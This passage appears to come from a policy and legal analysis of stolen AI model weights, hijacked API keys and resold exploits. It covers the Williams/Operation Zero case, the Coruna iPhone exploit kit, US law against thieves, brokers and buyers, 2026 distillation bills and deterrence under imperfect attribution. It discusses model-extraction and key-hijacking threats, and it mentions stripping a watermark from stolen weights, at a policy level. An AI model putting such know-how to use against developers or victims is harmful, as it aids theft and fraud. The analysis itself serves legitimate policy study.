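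Sources also give different sums for the sales. Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney for the District of Columbia, said that Williams had sold the tools for "up to $4 million" in cryptocurrency, while the US Department of State puts the payments at $1.3 million, the amount the court ordered him to forfeit. His written contracts with the broker promised a payment for each sale and more for technical support, so the larger figure may be what he could have earned under the contracts and the smaller one what he actually received. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million.

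Written contracts are surprising in this trade, but they solve some of the problems a seller of stolen weights would face. Williams could hand over a component and expect more money later because the broker wanted his help keeping it working. Contracts also leave evidence, so his sales were easier to reconstruct than a one-off cash sale would have been.

The US Department of Justice did not explain in its announcement how investigators caught Williams. TechCrunch, drawing on court papers, reported that Trenchant learned in October 2024 that an unauthorised broker had one of its products, and put Williams in charge of the internal inquiry. If that is right, he was well placed to direct attention towards somebody else. The investigation also started as one would after a fingerprint match on a suspect model, because the company recognised its own product in the wrong hands and then had to work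 out who could have taken it.

On 24 February 2026 Judge AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. Besides the $1.3 million, he had to forfeit a house, cryptocurrency, watches and jewellery.

### The broker and an unnamed buyer

Prosecutors had not named the broker when Williams pleaded guilty. On the day he was sentenced, the US government identified it as Matrix LLC, a Russian company that trades as Operation Zero, and imposed sanctions on it and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. The sanctions freeze any property the two have under American control and generally bar Americans from doing business with them. Officials can impose such sanctions without proving their case to a jury.

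Operation Zero openly offered rewards for exploits against American software and advertised the Russian government as a customer, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. Investigators could look up its name and owner, whereas the brokers of hijacked AI accounts mostly use aliases. The US Department of State says Zelenyuk had also set up a company in the United Arab Emirates to do business in Asia and the Middle East, probably in part to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts.

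The US Treasury says that Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", as quoted in Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026), but it hasn't named the buyer or published its evidence. A summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*, broadens this to "unauthorized third parties, including foreign customers". The Russian government could be the unnamed user, but Operation Zero's advertising doesn't prove that.

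### Coruna, one exploit kit with three known users

A week after the sentencing, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a set of iPhone exploits that had passed between several parties. The set contained 23 exploits, arranged into five chains, for versions of Apple's iOS from September 2019 to December 2023. A victim only had to open a web page. Hidden code on the page checked the phone's model and software, then sent the exploits that would work on it.

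Google first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using it. That summer it turned up on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and industrial suppliers, and attacked only selected iPhone users in one area. Google attributes this campaign to UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group. By the end of the year the kit was also on many fake Chinese finance sites, where it attacked vulnerable phones in any location and searched them for cryptocurrency wallets. Google attributes this to UNC6691, a financially motivated group operating from China.

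The evidence that all three had the same kit is very good. They used an identical framework, which disguised its text in the same unusual way, and delivered the same exploits. UNC6691 also carelessly put a debugging version online, which exposed the developers' internal names for each exploit and for the kit itself, "Coruna". Google could collect all this because each attacker had to send the code to victims.

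Google Threat Intelligence Group calls it "unclear" how the kit reached each of them. The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026) describes the kit as moving from the surveillance customer to the government-backed group and finally to the criminals, but this is only the order in which Google noticed them. One broker could have sold it to all three, or the criminals could have had it before the other two but used it after them. Google's suggestion of a market in "second hand" exploits fits either version.

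### Code that points to the wrong people

Coruna's exploits have extensive notes in native English, but the program that UNC6691 installed afterwards to steal from the wallets writes its log messages in Chinese. Google thinks, based on their style, that a language model may have written some of these messages. The difference in language suggests that an English-speaking team built the exploits and someone else added the theft program. An analyst who had captured only one of the two parts could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the whole attack.

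Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the mobile-security company iVerify, called an American origin for the hacking tools "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet" in Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026).

A second clue was that Coruna attacks two flaws also used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that Kaspersky discovered in 2023 when iPhones on its office network behaved strangely. Russia blamed that campaign on the NSA. Kaspersky at first played down the connection between Coruna and Triangulation, telling The Hacker News that it had seen no evidence of reused code and that any skilled team could have written its own exploits, since working ones for both flaws were public.

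Kaspersky's researchers then downloaded the kit, from links that still worked when Google published them, and compared the code. Kaspersky's *Coruna* concludes that one of the kit's five kernel exploits, which take over the core of the phone's operating system, is an updated version of the one from Triangulation. The exploit checks whether the phone runs iOS 17.2, although Apple had fixed the flaws it needs in a test version of iOS 16.5. That check would be pointless on its own, but it makes sense if the developers kept shared code for all five exploits, added the check for the newer ones, and rebuilt the whole set. By 26 March, Kaspersky (2026) was confident that the same author had written the kernel exploits in both operations.

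This is strong evidence of who wrote the code, but it would have been badly misleading about who used it. An analyst who found that exploit on a Ukrainian shop's website in the summer of 2025 and recognised it from Triangulation might well have blamed whoever had spied on Kaspersky, which Russia says was the NSA. Google suspects a Russian espionage group of the Ukrainian attacks. In WannaCry's case, shared code did help identify the user, because there was no sign that Lazarus had sold or published it. Once code has been sold, a match may identify only its author or an earlier customer.

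### The possible link to Trenchant

TechCrunch, citing two former employees, reported that Trenchant had probably designed Coruna. The researcher Costin Raiu, quoted by The Hacker News, pointed out that Trenchant uses bird names internally and that Coruna's exploits include "cassowary", "terrorbird" and "bluebird". The former employees' account is better evidence than the names, since they may have recognised the tools from their work. Only five of the 23 names in Google's list are clearly birds, and others include "Photon", "Gallium" and "Rocket". Naming themes are also common among programmers, so another developer could have chosen bird names.

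If Trenchant did build Coruna, Williams is an obvious suspect for the leak, and Operation Zero could have sold the kit on, a possibility TechCrunch raised. The dates fit, because Williams was stealing from 2022 to 2025 and Kaspersky's findings suggest the developers were working on the kit around December 2023. But he admitted to stealing eight components, and Coruna has 23 exploits. Unless some of those components contained several exploits each, at least 15 came from somewhere else. Another employee could have taken them, or a lawful customer could have passed the kit on. Google doesn't name the surveillance company whose customer it first caught using the kit, so that customer may have bought it legitimately.

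Each step in this story is believable, but the whole story is less certain than any single step. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance that Trenchant built Coruna, an 80% chance that Williams sold it if so, and an 80% chance that Operation Zero then supplied the later users. The whole story would have about a 51% chance of being true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The guilty plea doesn't raise that chance much, because it covers eight components that nobody has publicly matched to anything in the kit.

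| Link | Evidence | Confidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by Williams | Guilty plea | Proved | 87 months in prison |
| Sale to Operation Zero | Guilty plea for the sale, US government statements for the broker's name | Sale proved, broker officially named | Sanctions on the broker |
| Resale to an unnamed user | Treasury statement without published evidence | Official allegation | Part of the case for sanctions |
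| Trenchant as Coruna's developer | Two former employees, bird names | Plausible, unconfirmed | None known |
| Coruna's route through Williams and Operation Zero | Timing and opportunity | Speculative | None known |
| Use of Coruna by three parties | Matching code that Google captured | Very strong for the shared kit, weaker for who the users are | Google blacklisted the websites |

### Patches and hardware

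These cases differ from a theft of weights in two ways that affect what investigators and victims can do. One is that a software company can fix the flaw that an exploit depends on. Microsoft, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, patched the flaw that EternalBlue used a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Coruna doesn't work against the latest version of iOS. This limit may be why such an expensive kit ended up on fake finance sites, since each update leaves fewer phones worth attacking and gives the kit's owners less reason to keep it secret.

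Patches protect only those who install them, and WannaCry's victims had not. NotPetya could also use passwords stolen from one machine to reach patched machines nearby. In March 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three weeks to deal with three of the flaws that Coruna exploits, although Apple had fixed the last of the three in 2023. Still, a company that learns of a stolen exploit can make it much less useful by patching the flaw. The developer of a stolen model has no such remedy, because the thief's copy will keep working as well as it did on the day of the theft.

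The other difference is that a large model needs expensive hardware. WannaCry and Coruna ran on the victims' own computers and phones, so each new victim cost the attacker almost nothing. The price of servers limits how many people could use a frontier model's weights after a leak, and buying or renting servers may leave records that investigators can check. A buyer of stolen weights can avoid some of the cost and records by running the model on hijacked machines, as Google suspects UNC6508 of doing with a freely downloadable model. Hosting records would then lead investigators to the owner of those machines, who is another victim.

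## What the law must prove against each party

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer copies the weights of an unreleased model, along with an API key that a customer had sent to the support desk. A broker buys both and sells them to a man who uses them to run an investment fraud. American prosecutors can convict any one of the three without proving the rest of the chain. They must prove what that person did and what he knew or intended at the time. For the broker and the buyer, knowledge or intent is usually harder to prove than conduct. The numbers in the table are sections of Title 18 of the US Code, which contains most federal crimes.

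| Party | Main offences | State of mind | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Theft of trade secrets (1832), unauthorised access (1030(a)(2)) | Intent to benefit someone other than the owner, and knowledge or intent that the owner will suffer. For the access, intentional entry | Copying unrelated to his work, deleted logs, messages to a buyer |
| Broker | Trafficking in passwords (1030(a)(6)), access-device fraud (1029), buying or possessing stolen trade secrets (1832(a)(3)) | For the key, intent to defraud. For the weights, the thief's intent plus knowledge of the theft | Messages to the seller, prices, frequent replacement of dead keys |
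| Downstream user | Computer fraud (1030(a)(4)), possessing stolen trade secrets (1832(a)(3)), wire fraud (1343) | For the key and the final fraud, intent to defraud. For the weights, the same as the broker | Prompts, messages to victims, bank records |

### The insider

The obvious charge against the engineer, unauthorised access, may fail. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, covers people who enter a computer without permission or go into parts of it that are closed to them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who looked up a licence plate in a police database for money hadn't broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. The same reasoning would probably protect the engineer if his job gave him access to the weights, but it wouldn't if he had borrowed a colleague's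 login.

Theft of trade secrets is the better charge, and Peter Williams pleaded guilty to it. Prosecutors would have to show that the developer took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret, and that their secrecy made them valuable. The engineer's sale to a broker is good evidence of intent. If he had only taken the weights home to finish some work, he would have broken company rules but probably not this law.

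An older version of the law might not have covered the weights. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had taken Goldman Sachs's trading software, partly because the bank used the software itself and never meant to sell it. Congress amended the law that year to cover products and services "used in" commerce, which helps a developer that sells access to its model without selling the model itself.

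The engineer doesn't need to know who the final buyer will be. But if he knows or intends that the theft will benefit a foreign government, the offence becomes economic espionage, and the maximum sentence rises from 10 years to 15. Williams sold to a broker that advertised the Russian government as a customer, but he pleaded guilty only to trade-secret theft.

### What the broker knew

The law on stolen keys is fairly favourable to prosecutors. "Trafficking" includes obtaining a password in order to pass it on, so prosecutors don't have to wait for a sale. An API key seems to fit the definition of an access device, which includes codes that can obtain services. Dealing in stolen access devices is an offence if it brings in $1,000 within a year, and so is possessing fifteen or more. A broker with several hundred keys would easily pass either threshold. In its Storm-2139 complaint, Microsoft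 read the law more boldly and called the proxy server and the computers running de3u "counterfeit access devices". But each of these offences requires an intent to defraud.

A reseller's knowledge and intent are hard to prove because honest and dishonest resellers do much the same things. An engineer who copies a huge file to a private drive and wipes the log shows intent, but forwarding a key doesn't show that a reseller knew it was stolen, since cheap access can also come from free credits or a company's spare capacity. Prosecutors would have to rely on circumstantial evidence. For example, a reseller whose keys stopped working every few days, and who always had replacements, must have wondered why the keys kept failing.

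A broker of stolen weights will find it harder to claim ignorance, because no honest stranger would be selling the weights of an unreleased model. He could still claim that the seller described the file as a modified version of a free model. If the weights have since leaked publicly, he can also argue that they are no longer secret, but that wouldn't excuse buying them before the leak.

A broker can't escape liability just by refusing to ask where the weights or credentials came from. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case whose test courts also use in criminal trials, the Supreme Court treated a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was very likely true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A message such as "don't tell me where you got it" therefore makes a broker's knowledge easier to prove. Carelessness isn't enough, so a broker who never considered the source may have a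 defence.

He would have no such defence to a civil claim under the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, which covers anyone who knew, or ought to have known, that a secret came "directly or indirectly" from somebody who was using or disclosing it unlawfully. The developer would only have to show that a sensible buyer would have suspected something, even if the weights had passed through three other brokers first. The test also applies each time the buyer uses the secret, so an innocent buyer could become an unlawful user if he kept using the weights after receiving a convincing letter from the developer. However, a court may let someone who bought in good faith pay compensation instead of giving up the secret, in which case the developer might not get its weights deleted.

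American civil law has a similar test ("knows or has reason to know"), so the bigger difference is between civil and criminal law. A developer may be able to win damages from a broker even if prosecutors could not convict that broker.

### The buyer

The investment fraud is probably the easiest crime in the chain to prove. Wire fraud requires a scheme to cheat people out of money or property, an intent to defraud, and an electronic message sent across state or national borders. Prosecutors can prove all of this from the victims' messages and the bank records. They don't have to identify the model that wrote the messages, so they can convict the fraudster even if they never find the thief or the broker.

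To convict him of misusing the key as well, prosecutors would have to show that he knew he had no right to use it. His fraud doesn't prove that, because the broker may have lied to him about where the key came from, as Storm-2139's proxy operators may have lied to their users. Microsoft alleges that all seven end users acted knowingly, but its complaint doesn't include what any of them believed about the keys' source.

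A user who didn't steal the weights but runs them on their own computer never enters the developer's system, so hacking law probably doesn't apply to them. Trade-secrets law still applies, but prosecutors have to prove that the user knew about the theft.

### Conspiracy among strangers

A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and its members don't have to meet or know each other's names. In *United States v. Bruno* (1939), prosecutors charged 88 people with a single conspiracy to import and sell narcotics. The smugglers had no dealings with the retailers, but each group knew that the middlemen had to have the other. An appeals court accepted that this could be one conspiracy. (The Supreme Court later reversed the convictions on an unrelated point.)

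In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), by contrast, the Supreme Court held that there were several conspiracies, not one. A broker named Simon Brown had arranged fraudulent loans for many customers, most of whom had no connection with each other. Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel with a hub and spokes but no rim.

Trade in stolen weights may look like *Bruno*, because the engineer knows that a broker buys to resell. A pool of rented keys looks more like *Kotteakos*, because a fraudster in one country gains nothing from a customer in another country who wants free role-play.

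Even in the first case, the engineer has probably agreed only to the sale of stolen weights, not to the investment fraud. The scope of the agreement matters because, under *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), a conspirator is liable for other members' crimes if they further the conspiracy and are reasonably foreseeable. A broker who only suspects that a customer is committing fraud hasn't necessarily joined the fraud either. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), however, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company that had for years encouraged a small-town doctor to buy far more morphine than he could lawfully use. A broker who offered "unlimited scam messages" at a discount would face similar liability.

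### Racketeering and Microsoft's two lawsuits

The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, or RICO, lets prosecutors and private victims treat a series of crimes as the work of one "enterprise". The enterprise can be an informal group without a boss, but it needs a common purpose, relationships among its members and enough time to pursue that purpose. Its members must also have committed a pattern of crimes from a fixed list. The list includes theft of trade secrets, wire fraud and access-device fraud but not ordinary hacking, so Microsoft based its racketeering claim against Storm-2139 on the two kinds of fraud. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses.

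Microsoft also alleges in its complaint that "Each Defendant aided and abetted the actions of other Defendants" and that each was the agent of all the rest. Taken literally, this makes a user in Paraguay, who apparently made no prohibited images, the agent of a programmer in Hong Kong. American lawyers often include a paragraph like this to avoid leaving anyone out. Under *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a judge should give it little weight unless the rest of the complaint supports it with facts. Microsoft offers few facts about how the defendants knew each other.

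The racketeering claim has other weaknesses. The main activity lasted less than eight weeks, and the Supreme Court has said that crimes over a few weeks or months don't form a pattern unless they threaten to continue. Microsoft therefore depends on its prediction that the group would start again if it obtained more keys. The Court also held in *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1993) that a defendant must have some part in operating or managing the enterprise. Microsoft includes four users partly because they supplied "prompt engineering", but a customer who types a prompt does little, if anything, to manage the business.

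In June 2026 Microsoft applied racketeering law to people with even less visible contact. Amadey malware gets attackers into a computer, and StealC malware steals passwords. According to Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026), different criminals developed the two programs but relied on the same infrastructure, so the company's lawyers could treat both "as part of a single conspiracy". Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), a page of court papers, shows that the company sued five John Does in Miami. The court granted a temporary restraining order on 11 June and a preliminary injunction on 7 July.

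Microsoft says elsewhere that the two were "operating in concert", but when it announced the lawsuit, it wrote that the people behind such tools "may never interact directly". Both statements can be true if the developers knew they were part of a larger business, like the smugglers and retailers in *Bruno*. If they had only rented servers from the same provider, they would be closer to Simon Brown's customers. Cisco Talos's warning about compartmentalised attacks suggests that shared servers alone don't show which of these happened. The injunction doesn't settle it either, because at that stage a judge asks only whether the plaintiff is likely to win.

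This kind of pleading seems reasonable when the aim is to take control of servers that are infecting people's computers. Microsoft says it disrupted more than 200 control servers, and it makes little difference to the victims whether one conspiracy or two used them. The objection is much stronger when a plaintiff wants triple damages from a named person. He might have to pay, perhaps under a default judgment, for the crimes of strangers because they used the same software.

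### Whether the careless owner is liable

The only identifiable parties with money to pay the fraudster's victims may be the developer and the customer whose key he used. To win a negligence case against either, the victims would have to show that it owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a loss the law lets them recover. Carelessness may be the easiest of these to prove. Microsoft says it tells customers to check code for valid keys before publishing it, so a firm that leaks a key can't easily claim it wasn't warned.

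Courts once tended to hold that a stranger's deliberate crime broke the link between carelessness and harm. Under the modern rule, the crime doesn't automatically excuse the careless party if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. American courts worked through much of this issue in cases about keys left in vehicles. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver broke a traffic rule by leaving a truck unlocked in an alley with the key inside, and a thief ran somebody over. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., held the owner liable. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the California Supreme Court rejected a similar claim because the owner had no general duty to protect other road users from a thief's bad driving.

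An accounting firm that leaks an API key should foresee that somebody will run up its bill. It is less clear that the firm should foresee a thief selling the key to a broker whose customer uses it for investment fraud. The firm can also argue that its mistake made no difference, because the fraudster could have quickly rented another key. That argument would be weaker for a developer whose stolen model was the only one able to find a particular kind of security flaw, though it would still be unclear whether the developer owed a duty to strangers.

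Many states also restrict negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), hackers stole card numbers from a grocery chain, and the cardholders' banks sued the chain for the cost of the resulting fraud and lost. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), by contrast, thieves took employees' data from a Pennsylvania medical centre and used it to file false tax returns. The state's highest court allowed the employees to sue because the employer had required them to hand over the data and then allegedly stored it carelessly. A stranger who receives a fraudulent message has no such relationship with the accounting firm or the developer, so he would probably lose.

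Legislators could change this. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general and gives fraud victims no new right to sue. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies in September 2026. Even with such a duty, a victim would normally still have to prove that the theft caused their loss.

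### When a state is involved

A state is responsible for what its own agencies do. If an intelligence service buys stolen weights, the purchase is an act of the state, but the earlier theft may not be. The usual tests for attributing an act to a state come from articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them.

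Under Article 8, a private person's conduct counts as the state's if he acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice reads "control" strictly. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, it held that the United States had paid, trained and equipped the Contra rebels but wasn't responsible for their abuses, because nobody had shown that it controlled the operations in which the abuses took place. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later proposed a looser test of "overall control" for organised groups, which the International Court rejected for this purpose in 2007. A government that regularly buys from a broker is therefore probably not responsible for how the broker's suppliers get their goods, but it would be responsible for the theft of a particular model if it had ordered it.

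Article 11 covers a state that acknowledges private conduct and adopts it as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and the court treated the continued occupation as an act of the state. A government that secretly buys stolen weights benefits from the theft but doesn't acknowledge it, as Article 11 requires.

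The duty of due diligence is attractive to victims because they don't have to prove that a state controlled the attacker. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid them, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and hadn't warned anyone. The court also stated that a country may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. France and the Netherlands, among others, accept that a binding duty of this kind applies to cyber operations. Britain has said that there isn't yet enough state practice to establish one, and in 2015 a UN group of government experts included it only as a voluntary norm.

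The dispute matters for the American accusations of distillation. The agencies' phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" describes much less than direction or control, but awareness could be relevant to a duty of due diligence. In July 2026, American officials raised the matter directly with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026). Those meetings would make it harder for Beijing to claim that it didn't know. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific promises. The United States would still have to show that the distillation violated its rights as a state, not just an American company's terms of use.

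### Bills on model theft in 2026

Existing American law is poorly suited to distillation through paid accounts. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, points out that a subscriber with a valid key isn't breaking in, and that a provider's terms bind the customer who accepted them but not someone who gets the answers through an intermediary. Answers that any customer can obtain are not trade secrets, even if the weights are. Tiwari thinks *Compulife v. Newman* might help providers. The defendants in that case had hired a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website, and an appeals court held that using a bot to take more than any person could gather by hand might be improper, even though each quote was public. It is uncertain whether that reasoning would apply to a paying customer with express permission to send prompts.

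The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill aimed at foreign companies, would have the government identify foreign "model extraction attacks" and publish a list of those responsible. The government could then freeze their property or put them on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 after a session on 22 April.

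The bill as introduced would not cover the engineer, because it defines extraction as querying a model, not copying its weights. It would cover a broker that is a "fraudulent account network provider", meaning a foreign entity that "knowingly and intentionally" supplies accounts to let certain foreign users get around a provider's location limits. The broker's knowledge would therefore still matter, but officials would not have to prove it to a jury. They could infer the purpose of the querying from its volume, coordination and timing, much the same signs that Anthropic cited against the Chinese companies.

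The Center for Data Innovation (2026) supports legislation but thinks this definition is too broad, because it relies heavily on violations of terms of service. A company writes its own terms, so it could largely decide what counts as an attack.

The bill as introduced also creates no new crime of extraction, so prosecutors would still have to use existing offences. A report by the House's China committee recommended referring cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. For stolen weights, the government can already use the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. It provides for sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens the country's security or economy. That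 could include a buyer who had no part in the break-in.

In August, senators introduced a related bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Other proposals would make it easier for AI companies to share information about attacks (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026) or set voluntary standards for preventing them (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*).

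In November Tiwari described the House bill and the August Senate bill as still in committee. Supporters had hoped to attach the House bill to the annual defence bill, a route that Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* mentions. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add three export-control measures to the defence bill. All three concern chips or chipmaking machines.

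## Whether deterrence survives resale

Punishing one thief deters others only if they expect to be punished too. Thieves who sell what they steal have some reason not to expect this, because the later misuse leads investigators to someone else.

### The arithmetic of a sale

In the simplest account of deterrence, a threat works when the penalty, multiplied by the chance that investigators trace the offender, exceeds his gain. Suppose a thief stands to gain $1 million from a stolen model and would mind the penalty as much as losing $2 million. The threat then deters him only if investigators have more than a 50% chance of tracing him.

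If he uses the model himself, investigators can reach him in two ways. Say they have a 0.3 chance of tracing the theft and a 0.4 chance of tracing the use. He escapes only if both attempts fail, so the chance that they catch him is

1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58.

His expected penalty is $1.16 million, and the theft isn't worth it.

Now suppose he sells the model for $1 million. Investigators still trace the use 40% of the time, but they arrive at the buyer, and only a quarter of those traces lead on to the thief. His risk from the use falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and the total becomes

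1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37.

His expected penalty is now $740,000, so the theft pays. To deter him again, the penalty would have to be worth about $2.7 million.

These figures assume that the two investigations succeed or fail independently, that every successful trace ends in punishment, and that the thief knows the odds and is neither cautious nor reckless. They also assume that he earns as much by selling the model as by using it. This last assumption is the easiest to doubt, because the buyer also risks punishment. A 0.4 chance of a $2 million penalty gives the buyer an expected loss of $800,000. If the model is worth $1 million to him, he won't pay more than $200,000 for it. At that price the theft isn't worth the risk to the thief, so resale strengthens deterrence in this case.

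Resale therefore helps a thief most when the buyer has little fear of punishment. An intelligence service, or a fraudster whose government doesn't extradite its citizens, might pay close to the full $1 million. Resale also helps a thief who can sell the same thing many times, such as model weights.

| What the thief does | Gain | Chance of tracing | Expected penalty | Does the theft pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
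| Uses the model himself | $1 million | 0.58 | $1.16 million | No |
| Sells one copy for $1 million | $1 million | 0.37 | $0.74 million | Yes |
| Sells one copy for $200,000 | $0.2 million | 0.37 | $0.74 million | No |
| Sells ten copies for $200,000 each | $2 million | 0.76 | $1.51 million | Yes |

At $200,000 a copy, the theft starts to pay with the seventh buyer. Each sale brings in $200,000 but adds at most $140,000 to the expected penalty. (This assumes that the price holds up and that a court would punish ten sales no more severely than one.)

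### High stakes and late investigations

The example treats the chances of tracing as fixed. Lindsay's 2015 article on deterring cyberattacks, *Tipping the Scales*, argued that tracing becomes more likely as the stakes rise. Victims rarely pay for a thorough investigation of a small theft, but they probably will for a large one, with a government's help. An ambitious attacker must also study the target, stay hidden for longer and avoid mistakes, any one of which may expose him. Lindsay used this to explain why there are many small anonymous attacks and few large ones. If he is right, the failure to deter small attacks is poor evidence about whether large ones can be deterred.

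The argument fits the difference between keys and weights quite well. No police force will send detectives abroad over a $3,000 bill run up on an accounting firm's stolen key, but the FBI would investigate the theft of a frontier model's weights, and several intelligence agencies probably would too.

Deterrence works less well when access is resold, because the stakes may become clear only after the sale. A thief may sell a key for a few dollars and learn months later that somebody used it to break into a hospital. Investigators will then work much harder, but the provider may already have deleted the prompts, and the firm that lost the key may have no record of how it got out. The care and effort that the hospital attack required could expose the user, but not the thief, whose part was small and easy.

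### When better attribution weakens deterrence

In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) used a mathematical model to show that better attribution doesn't always improve deterrence.

In their model, several potential attackers face one defender, and at most one of them gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then receives a signal (all its evidence about whether an attack happened and who carried it out) and decides whom to punish. It benefits from punishing a guilty party but is harmed by punishing an innocent one, so it punishes only when it is confident enough of guilt. For example, if the benefit is a quarter as large as the harm, it has to be more than 75% sure.

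Each attacker compares his gain with how much attacking *raises* his chance of punishment. This improves on the simple condition because someone who would be blamed anyway has less reason to refrain from attacking.

An attacker who becomes more aggressive also leads the others to attack more, because the defender blames him for more of what it sees and blames them less. Baliga gave an example in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, saying that once the United States suspects Russia, "anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia". The model doesn't include sales, but a notorious broker might protect his suppliers and customers in a similar way if investigators readily attribute everything on his server to him.

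Baliga and colleagues model a defender who can miss an attack, see one that didn't happen, or blame the wrong party. In their model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. Noticing more attacks also strengthens it if the defender can correctly identify the newly noticed attackers, or if noticing an attack has no bearing on how well the defender can identify the attacker. Two other improvements can weaken deterrence.

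Baliga and colleagues imagine the United States trying to deter North Korea, which gains a third as much from an attack as it loses from retaliation. The United States is willing to retaliate if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that an attack has happened. Its only evidence is suspicious traffic from North Korean servers, which it sees in 75% of attacks, but also 25% of the time when there has been no attack. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time, and the United States retaliates two-thirds of the times it sees the traffic.

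Then the Americans discover a snippet of code that only North Koreans use. They find it in a quarter of attacks and always retaliate when they do. But traffic without the snippet now looks more like a false alarm, because only half of all attacks produce such traffic, so the Americans retaliate against it only a third of the time. Although the United States has strictly better evidence than before, North Korea now attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter.

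A watermark in a model's weights could have the same effect. Once investigators expect to find a mark, they may hesitate to accuse someone whose copy lacks one, even if they have other good evidence. That would help any thief who knew how to remove the watermark.

Detecting more attacks can also backfire if the newly detected ones are hard to attribute. In a second example, Iran tries to deter Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but anything that looks like a Saudi attack is one. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Then Iran begins to detect the attacks it used to miss, but mistakes them for Saudi ones. It can no longer trust the signs of a Saudi attack, so it stops retaliating when it sees them, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. Since some Saudi attacks look Israeli,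 Iran also loses confidence in the signs of an Israeli attack. It then never retaliates, and both countries attack whenever they can.

In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, published in The National Interest, Baliga and his co-authors conclude that a defender may be better off not detecting some attacks. That would be bad advice for an AI provider, because a provider that detects misuse through a relay can close the account even though it may not know which customer is responsible. Their deterrence model leaves out that benefit. The result also depends on attackers knowing how good the defender's evidence is. As Baliga and his co-authors acknowledge, a defender that improves its evidence in secret can only gain. Most buyers of a $60 subscription to hijacked models probably have little idea what providers can detect.

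The model's result on commitment is more useful here. If the defender can commit in advance to a policy of retaliation, every attacker attacks less. The best policy puts extra pressure on attackers who are easy to identify or who would respond most to a slightly higher risk, rather than retaliating more after every signal or concentrating on the most aggressive attackers. In a resale chain, the target might be a broker with a business to lose rather than a military hacker who would attack regardless.

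### Making the source answer for the buyer

A victim who cannot reach the user might threaten the user's supplier instead. Strategists debated this idea at length for nuclear terrorism, fearing that a state might give terrorists a bomb and deny all knowledge of it.

Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argued that a state that gave terrorists a nuclear weapon could not expect to stay anonymous. They used a database of ordinary terrorist attacks to see how often investigators had identified the group responsible.

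| Attacks | Share attributed to a group |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 deaths | 40% |
| More than 100 deaths | 73% |
| 10 or more deaths, in the US or a major ally | 97% |

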